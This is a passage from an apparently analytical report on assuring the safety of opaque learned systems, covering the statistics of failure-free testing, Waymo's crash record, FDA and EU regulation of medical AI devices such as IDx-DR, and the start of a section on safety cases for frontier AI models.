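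Restricting a system to a narrow domain also controls only the conditions its designers thought to list. Uber's car could drive itself only on routes the company had mapped in detail, at no more than 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow. The fleet had covered the 11-mile loop in Tempe about 50,000 times. The limits on route, speed and weather did not stop a pedestrian from crossing where there was no crosswalk.

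## Testing and operating experience as a substitute for understanding

Uber's 50,000 trips round an 11-mile loop add up to 550,000 miles. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen put the US death rate at about one for every 74 million miles driven, so the trips could show almost nothing about how often the car would kill somebody. The idea behind such driving is still reasonable. If engineers can neither understand a learned component nor fully guard against its failures, they can run it and count the failures. With enough failure-free running, they might not need to understand it.

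### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate as high as p need n to be so large that a system that bad would very probably have failed by then. If α is the risk they accept of being fooled by luck, they need

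(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

For small p, this gives

n = ln(1/α) / p

To show with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per use is below p, testers need about ln(1/0.05)/p, or 3/p, uses without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row. If the system fails once, they need about 4.7/p uses in total, and if it fails twice, about 6.3/p. The same formulas work for failures per hour or per mile.

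The calculation is easy, but its conditions are hard to meet. Testers have to draw the uses at random from real operation, in the right proportions, and recognise every failure. Nothing that matters may change afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions very demanding even for a claim of one failure in 1,000.

Aviation's target is far stricter. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the life of all aircraft of one type. For a modern airliner type, those aircraft together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the familiar limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

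| Claim | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| Fewer road deaths than the US average of one per 74 million miles | 222 million miles |
| Less than a tenth of that death rate | 2.2 billion miles |
| Less than a hundredth of that death rate | 22 billion miles |
| Less than one catastrophic aircraft failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

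Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night, the test would last more than three centuries.

Two papers from 1993 established this limit for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers repair faults, but this too takes too much testing. The second combines separately written versions of a program. This helps greatly only if the versions fail independently, which testers cannot establish at such low failure rates, just as they cannot for a car's two perception systems.

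Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the strictest requirements lay near or beyond the limit of what engineers could demonstrate, even if the software met them. Bloomfield and Rushby take from this work the rule that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing.

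Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower death rate, they arrived at 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites their paper for its argument that the public will need measures other than side-by-side comparison.

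Driverless cars may have to be safer than the average driver. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who thought that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although that is a tenth of the present number of road deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe.

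### What design analysis adds

Airliners are approved despite the 50% rule because it applies only when assessors know nothing else about the system. Assessors also learn about an airliner by reading its design, tracing its requirements and reviewing its code. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with test results.

Let q be the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the system contains no faults at all. If it does contain faults, it fails with some unknown probability p in each hour. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is

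[q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The method is called conservative because the assessor, who does not know p, uses whichever value makes the result worst. For a system that has run for 10,000 hours, with q at 95%, that value is about one failure in 41,000 hours. A fault that rare would probably not show up in those 10,000 hours but would very likely appear in the next 100,000.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Chance of 100,000 more hours without failure |
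|---|---|
| 99% | At least 99.3% |
| 95% | At least 96.4% |
| 50% | At least 60% |
| None, with every failure rate equally likely | 9% |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the benefit as a factor of ten: with 95% prior confidence, n hours of success make another 10n hours of success likely. But testing adds little to the assessor's confidence. Before the test, the assessor could already put the chance of 100,000 good hours at 95% or more, and 10,000 hours of testing raised that by little more than one percentage point. An airliner would also need prior confidence above 95%, since even a 3.6% chance of a catastrophe in its first 100,000 hours is far too high.

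### Releasing a fleet in stages

A new type of aircraft flies far fewer than a billion hours in its first year. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which the developer needs confidence only for the next stage of operation. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin with. That year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Five tenfold increases lead from 10,000 hours to a billion.

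Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it where the developer has justified confidence beforehand. He also points out that the first passengers run a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the risk but think it ethically acceptable if it is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers the estimate of it. Their answer also depends on prior confidence, because without it the developer would be using the first passengers to find out whether the risk was tolerable.

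During these early years, aviation also benefits from the requirement that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, because a fault will usually cause a lesser incident first. Airlines report these incidents, investigators examine them, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which such repairs considerably improve long-run safety, even if some are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

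An assessor can hardly give q any value above zero for a neural network, because a developer who has measured a 1% error rate on test images knows that the network has faults. The assessor could start from a weaker belief, for instance that dangerous failures are rarer than some limit, but would need a reason for it. For conventional software, that reason comes from understanding the design, which is not possible with an opaque network. A good record from the previous version gives some support, but less once retraining has changed which images the network gets wrong. The developer of an opaque system is therefore much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

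### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest operating record of any system that depends heavily on learned components. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to figures Waymo (2026) announced in September.

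Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads. According to its safety page, the benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Analysts give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. They count every crash in which a Waymo car was in transport and made contact, whoever caused it.

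Multiplying the human rates by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

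The intervals treat the human rates as exact and crashes as independent, so they cover only random variation in the number of Waymo's own crashes. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), had already found statistically significant reductions for all three outcomes.

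Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. This difference is plausible because a careful driver can avoid many intersection collisions but has less control over being hit from behind.

Bias in the comparison is a more serious worry than luck. Many people never report their crashes to the police, so Waymo's analysts assume that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raise the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

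Koopman and Widen raise another possible bias, which they call a risk subsidy. A new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and other equipment that many older cars lack, so its computer could drive worse than a person would in the same vehicle and still have a better safety record than the average driver. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested for this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the gap.

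Most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knew the answer. The journalist Timothy B. Lee told The Argument, for its article *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, that outside analysis would be more credible, but that Waymo had published the data and nobody else had done the analysis.

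The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since done some of it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this count, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The independent result supports Waymo's main claim, but results varied more between cities than the company's own figures suggest.

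### Whether the record settles the death rate

In 2024, Koopman and Widen thought robotaxi companies might need a hundred times their existing mileage before anyone could say much about deaths. Waymo has now driven about that far, and the evidence on deaths is still uncertain.

At the US average of one death per 74 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce 3.7 deaths. If no one had died, average drivers would have about a 2.5% chance of doing as well, which most statisticians would accept as evidence of a lower rate. With a single death, the chance of doing at least that well rises to 12%, and the evidence is no longer convincing. One crash, possibly caused by another driver, could therefore change the conclusion. The average is also only a rough guide here, because it includes highways and country roads.

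Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it groups them with serious injuries. Koopman makes the same point about the whole industry in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* His rule of thumb in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* is that demonstrating a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death.

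Three serious crashes where 58 were expected make a lower death rate likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation is Waymo's own. Koopman and Widen also question how accurately one can predict deaths from less severe crashes, partly because one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

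A dispute in New York shows how little a few crashes can prove. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes rejects the comparison and notes that one incident makes up a third of the evidence. An estimate from three crashes has a wide margin of error, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Waymo's comparison with average drivers rests on equally few serious crashes, but its conclusion holds because the difference is much larger. Professional drivers may well be harder to beat, and Waymo says there are no public data for a proper comparison with them.

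### New software and new cities

The 271 million miles cover many versions of the software. Koopman argues that any update, change of equipment or expansion into a new area can weaken predictions based on the old record. Waymo replies that it evaluates each release before putting it on the road. It adds that researchers commonly pool versions because splitting the data would leave too little for each one, and that studies of emergency braking, for example, combine systems from several manufacturers.

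Both points are correct, but Waymo concedes in its reply that something other than the crash record has to justify each new release. For example, a September 2025 release led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Nobody could have predicted the fault from the earlier crash record, and the later crash totals did not reveal it either, because Waymo knew of no resulting collisions.

A large fleet can collect some evidence about each software release. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four longest-established areas, so a release used for two months would cover about 30 million miles. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 113 injury crashes, about six of them serious, and 0.4 deaths. Waymo could therefore notice quickly if a release caused many more injuries, but no release would stay in use long enough for Waymo to establish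 its death rate.

Results from one city don't transfer directly to a new one, because crash rates differ between cities. Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. None of the cities in the record has much snow. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and an average driver would have a 15% chance of having none. The 87% reduction in less severe injuries there is much better supported.

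Robotaxis that run the same software also share its weaknesses. After a power cut, one person may drive badly while others cope, but the robotaxis may all make the same mistake. Koopman and Widen give failed traffic signals, overloaded mobile networks and a faulty update as examples of events that could affect hundreds of cars at once. The formulas for testing assume that failures are independent, and a long run of ordinary days doesn't test that assumption. Waymo answers that its cars cover enough ground to meet many difficult situations regularly. This is persuasive for situations such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, but less so for citywide emergencies, which even a very large fleet may experience only a few times.

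There is much less evidence for other companies. US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate crash rates without the mileage. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, even by a company with a good record, and wants regulators to require mileage reporting. Waymo supports better reporting.

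### Blame and the distribution of harm

Companies often point out that other drivers cause most of their crashes. Boing Boing's *waymo robotaxis drive better than humans* (2025) reports that Lee reviewed 38 Waymo crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 that involved an airbag or an alleged injury. He found only one that was clearly Waymo's fault and three in which he could not be sure. Koopman thinks fault is the wrong test. If another car runs a red light and the robotaxi has time to stop but doesn't, the law may blame only the other driver, yet a better robotaxi would have prevented the crash. This objection doesn't apply to Waymo's main figures, because they include crashes regardless of fault.

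Koopman's other objection would apply even if the death rate were known exactly. He imagines an outcome he does not expect, in which automated cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He argues that a total can improve while some group becomes much less safe, and that the public would not accept this. He therefore treats a lower overall rate as one of several conditions that a car must meet separately. Others include not shifting risk on to vulnerable people and not breaking traffic rules without good reason.

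The usual reply is that people also die when deployment is delayed. Koopman and Widen describe a RAND study that favoured releasing automated cars once they were even 10% safer than human drivers, on the ground that waiting for near-perfection would lead to more deaths. Koopman doesn't ask for perfection, but his conditions could still hold back a system that would reduce deaths overall. Whether that is right is a question about fairness that more miles of driving can't settle.

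Crash figures can show whether harm is shifting onto vulnerable road users, as Koopman fears. So far Waymo's figures show the opposite, with injury crashes down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But these categories are too broad to reveal a danger confined to children near school buses until several children have been hurt, so regulators also need to count violations and near misses.

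### Failure rates that experience can support

Bloomfield and Rushby roughly associate weak assurance with a failure rate of 10⁻³, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance with 10⁻⁹. Operating evidence gathered before release can support only the weaker end of this range. A developer who runs a system for 10,000 hours without a failure can claim a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This may be enough for a system that reads signs aloud to an attentive pilot, even without any knowledge of how the network works, provided the tests represent real use.

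Waymo's record indicates that a large fleet can support stronger claims. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, its cars have driven for about 13.6 million hours. They had three serious crashes in that time, so the true rate of such crashes is very probably below 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Operating experience can therefore support claims of rates near 10⁻⁶ per hour, but only after release, for a mixture of software versions and in places where the cars already drive. The developer still needs other evidence to justify the first million miles and each later update.

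The road death rate is just beyond this range, but a larger fleet should bring it within range in the next few years. Showing a rate ten or a hundred times lower would take billions of miles, and the software and the traffic would change in that time. Aviation's limit is out of reach, because Waymo's fleet would need about 330 years to complete three billion hours at its pace in the first half of 2026.

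Bloomfield and Rushby link the two weaker rates to the lower levels of existing standards, such as D and C in aviation software. The draft aviation standard for machine learning stops at level C, close to the limit of what statistical evidence can support. For a more critical function, the developer needs either a network simple enough to analyse or an assured guard that doesn't depend on the network.

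## Fixed designs and clinical evidence: medical devices

Medical regulators have long accepted treatments that nobody could fully explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Today a new drug needs clinical trials. Researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo or the usual treatment, then compare the results. Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but the treatment, so a clear difference in results must come from the drug.

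Aviation engineers try to show that dangerous failures almost never happen, whereas a drug that harms some patients may still gain approval if it helps enough of the others. A trial with a few hundred or a few thousand patients can often show whether a drug meets that standard, although such a trial is far too small to measure very rare failures.

Doctors also have good reason to distrust explanations of why a treatment should work. In the 1980s many gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial then found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

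### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) applied this tradition to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He argued that because medicine's causal theories are incomplete and sometimes wrong, it matters more that a medical AI system has been shown to be accurate than that anyone can explain its answers. He therefore rejected the view that a trustworthy system must justify its recommendations by causes and principles that experts in the field accept, a standard that many drugs and doctors do not meet. If an opaque model misses five cancers in 100 and an interpretable one misses eight, choosing the interpretable model means missing three more cancers in every 100.

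London and Cynthia Rudin disagree less than they seem to, because her rule permits an opaque model when no interpretable one performs as well, which is the case London cares about. They disagree more about what testing can catch. The pneumonia model, for example, misjudged asthma patients. A trial might have exposed the mistake, but only after some of those patients were harmed, whereas a reviewer could find it without putting anyone at risk.

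*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had allowed autonomous systems for several years.

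### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Regular screening prevents most of the resulting blindness, but many patients never see an eye specialist. The AI system IDx-DR examines retinal photographs that staff take at an ordinary doctor's practice and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. No doctor checks the photographs first. Some of its neural networks detect particular kinds of damage, such as small haemorrhages, so the system is partly interpretable, but nobody could decide whether to approve it by reading its weights.

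*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Staff with standard training operated the system. For comparison, certified photographers took wider images and scans of the retina's layers, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

The researchers had set thresholds in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, and 96.1% of participants had images the system could use. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the threshold.

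The system missed about 25 of the 198 people who had the disease. An aircraft warning system that missed one danger in eight would not be certified at a high criticality level. The FDA could accept this rate because many of these patients would otherwise not have been examined, and because screening is repeated. Repetition helps less than it seems to, because a frozen model tends to repeat its mistakes, although the disease usually becomes easier to see as it worsens.

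The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system and, unusually, accepts legal liability by contract. Competitors have followed the same route. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a system from AEYE Health, with over 1,200 patients in total.

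### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The IDx-DR trial measured how often the system agreed with specialists, whereas a drug trial usually measures what happens to patients. For retinopathy the difference matters little, because doctors already know that early treatment saves sight. For other diseases, finding more cases may lead only to more unnecessary treatment.

A more serious difference is that a model depends on what the local cameras, scanners and staff supply, whereas a tablet has the same composition in every hospital and is checked for this at the factory. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, so they could use clues that had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

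A model can become less reliable when the patients change, even if the equipment stays the same. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of cancer, about 20% have cancer. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (2026), a study of skin images, found that calibration drifted when the patient group changed. Adjusting a single parameter for the new group did not reliably fix this.

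The share of positive results that are correct can also change with how common the disease is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the IDx-DR trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease, which implies that about three in four positive results were correct. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, about half of the same system's positive results would be correct.

Drugs are also given to varied patients, but knowing how a drug works helps doctors adjust its use. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove a drug will give less of it to a patient with kidney failure. Nobody can make this kind of adjustment for an opaque model. London's comparison is therefore stronger under the conditions of the trial than outside them.

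Developers can fix some of this by treating a change in inputs as seriously as a drug company treats a change in composition. The maker of IDx-DR did so when it moved to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023, designed with advice from the FDA. This approach works for changes the developer knows about, but a hospital may update its scanner's software without telling anyone.

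### From locked algorithms to planned changes

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains that the FDA's early decisions authorised only "locked" algorithms, the agency's term for frozen models, because a model that kept learning could diverge from the version it had reviewed. Locking keeps the evidence applicable to the model in use, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer has to apply again if correcting them involves a significant change.

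In 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this. Manufacturers would describe future updates in their original application and could then make them within approved safety limits, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) reported. The agency issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

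*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the permitted modifications, the methods and acceptance criteria for each, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The guidance also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The plans relax the fixed-design principle less than their history suggests. The result is usually a series of frozen models, each of which must pass tests the FDA approved before the model existed.

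### Working through a plan

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update made under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. The updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, the company also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

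Figures make the procedure easier to follow. Suppose the maker of a retinopathy system has a similar plan:

1. **Allowed change.** The company may retrain the network on new photographs from the same camera. A different camera or a different group of patients falls outside the plan.
2. **Test data.** The test set has 1,000 patients, 240 of them with the disease, from clinics that supplied no training images.
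3. **Acceptance threshold.** Sensitivity must be at least 85% and specificity at least 82.5%. The 95% interval must also rule out a loss of more than five percentage points of sensitivity against the current version, both overall and in each named subgroup.
4. **Release.** If the new model fails any test, the company keeps the old one. If it passes, a few clinics receive it first, and the company tracks the share of positive results and of unusable images.
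5. **Rollback.** If either share leaves its agreed range, the clinics go back to the previous version while the company investigates.

The old version detects 210 of the 240 patients with the disease, and the new one detects 213. Both versions examine the same patients, so the comparison depends on those about whom they disagree. Let b be the number that only the new version finds, c the number that only the old version finds, and n the number with the disease. Then

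difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the new version finds 12 people whom the old version misses, and misses nine whom the old version finds, its detection rate is 1.25 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to +5. The new version passes despite missing those nine people.

Now suppose 40 of the 240 belong to one ethnic group, and in this group b is 1 and c is 3. The new version is worse by five points, with an interval from roughly −15 to +5. It fails, even though a difference of two patients could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed about one patient in ten, the company would need around 150 patients with the disease from this group to pass. But if the subgroup rule were dropped, the company could unknowingly release a model that had become much worse for these patients.

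A company that only compared each version with the one before could release a series of models, each slightly worse than the last. Fibresolve's plan prevents this by also keeping the original targets fixed. Repeated attempts are another risk, because a model that is worse by exactly the permitted margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing the comparison by luck. If a company tries 20 such models on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testing them all on one set repeats the problem with the airport sign reader, whose developers used their test images to guide training. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new test patients.

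### What evidence authorised devices have

The number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found change plans in only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. The final guidance on these plans was published in December 2024, so the share may well have risen since.

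Most of these devices never went through a trial like IDx-DR's. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the three main routes to the US market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of device with low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. The third route, 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. About 95% of the 2024 group took this route.

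*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined 903 devices on the FDA's list. Clinical performance studies were reported for only a little over half of them at the time of authorisation, and about a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Some devices without a reported study may not need one. For instance, software that removes noise from a scan makes no diagnosis, so laboratory tests may be enough. Public summaries can also leave out studies that the FDA has seen. Even so, London's argument depends on verified accuracy, and outsiders cannot find that verification for many devices.

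The summaries also make it hard for a hospital to judge whether a device suits its own patients. They include the sex of the people in the data for 43.5% of the 168 devices from 2024, and race or ethnicity for 15.5%.

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices and found that 60 of them had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. These findings fit the view that trials before release would have caught some of the faults, but they don't prove it. The FDA's list of AI devices includes whole scanners, which may be recalled for reasons unrelated to the AI model, and people are more likely to notice faults in widely sold devices.

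Recalls also miss the errors that matter most for diagnostic AI. Staff notice at once when a program crashes, but if it fails to detect a small tumour, the patient may come back two years later with a larger one, and staff may not connect the two events. A low number of recalls is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless somebody regularly checks a sample of the model's negative results.

### Generative AI

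IDx-DR gives one of a few fixed results, so researchers can count its errors. A generative model writes text, and many answers to one question may be acceptable. Before anyone can calculate the sensitivity of a program that summarises a patient's history, for example, doctors have to decide which omissions count as errors. The device's maker may also build on another company's foundation model, in which case the design stays fixed only as long as that company doesn't alter or withdraw the model.

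MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has not settled how it would assess such a device. On 18 August it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests grading devices on two scales, how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports both scales but asks the FDA to refine them. For evidence before release, the paper proposes a competency assessment, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. Monitoring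 after release would depend on the risk.

Medical schools assess doctors in a similar way, through examinations followed by supervised practice. Examiners can ask only a small sample of questions because people who answer those well can usually handle similar ones. That assumption is less justified for neural networks, so more of the evidence has to come from the clinical stage.

The paper also considers letting developers of foundation models file information about them with the FDA, for use in reviews of devices built on those models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

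### Two laws in the European Union

In the EU, most AI medical devices will have to satisfy two laws. The Medical Devices Regulation, or its counterpart for laboratory tests, already requires independent inspection companies to assess all but the simplest devices. The AI Act classifies AI in products that need this assessment as high-risk, and adds requirements for data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The Medical Device Coordination Group, an EU advisory body, justifies the overlap by noting that device law covers the risks of software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI (MDCG, 2025).

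Medical device manufacturers wanted a single procedure under device law. When the EU amended the AI Act this summer, it gave machinery makers an equivalent but did not give device makers theirs, as MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

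By exempting unchanged designs, the amended law may discourage improvement. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that all the requirements apply once the design changes significantly. A company might therefore keep selling an old model instead of retraining it. For systems that do go through an AI Act assessment, the law has an equivalent of the American change plans. Changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not require another one.

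The arrangement may not last. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply to them directly. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposed reforms to device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from inspections, but the warning has some force because device law would need the AI-specific requirements that the coordination group found missing before the exemptions took effect. The full Parliament and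 the member states still have to agree on the reform.

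## Safety cases for frontier AI models

IDx-DR does one job, and its trial measured how often it got that job wrong. But customers use the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) to write software, summarise contracts and plan experiments. Its developer learns about many of these uses only after release.

The generality of frontier models makes all three responses harder to apply. Learning assurance starts by defining an operational design domain that the training data must match, but a model that answers anyone about anything has no such domain. Restricting the model to a few well-defined inputs would remove the generality that people pay for. A guard needs a definition of danger that a simple program can check, and no measurement as simple as an altimeter reading shows whether a page of text is dangerous.

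General models also pose different hazards from landing aids, because they can be dangerous even when their output is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby give the examples of a model helping someone make a biological weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. ISO 21448 extended car safety from malfunctions to tasks that the car performs poorly, but in these examples the model performs the task well, so comparing its output with the user's request would reveal no fault.

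*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover what a general model can do only after training it. Developers often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue by comparison. For example, the maker of a program that evaluates bids for government contracts might argue that the program does no worse than the current procedure, even though nobody ever certified that procedure.

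### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

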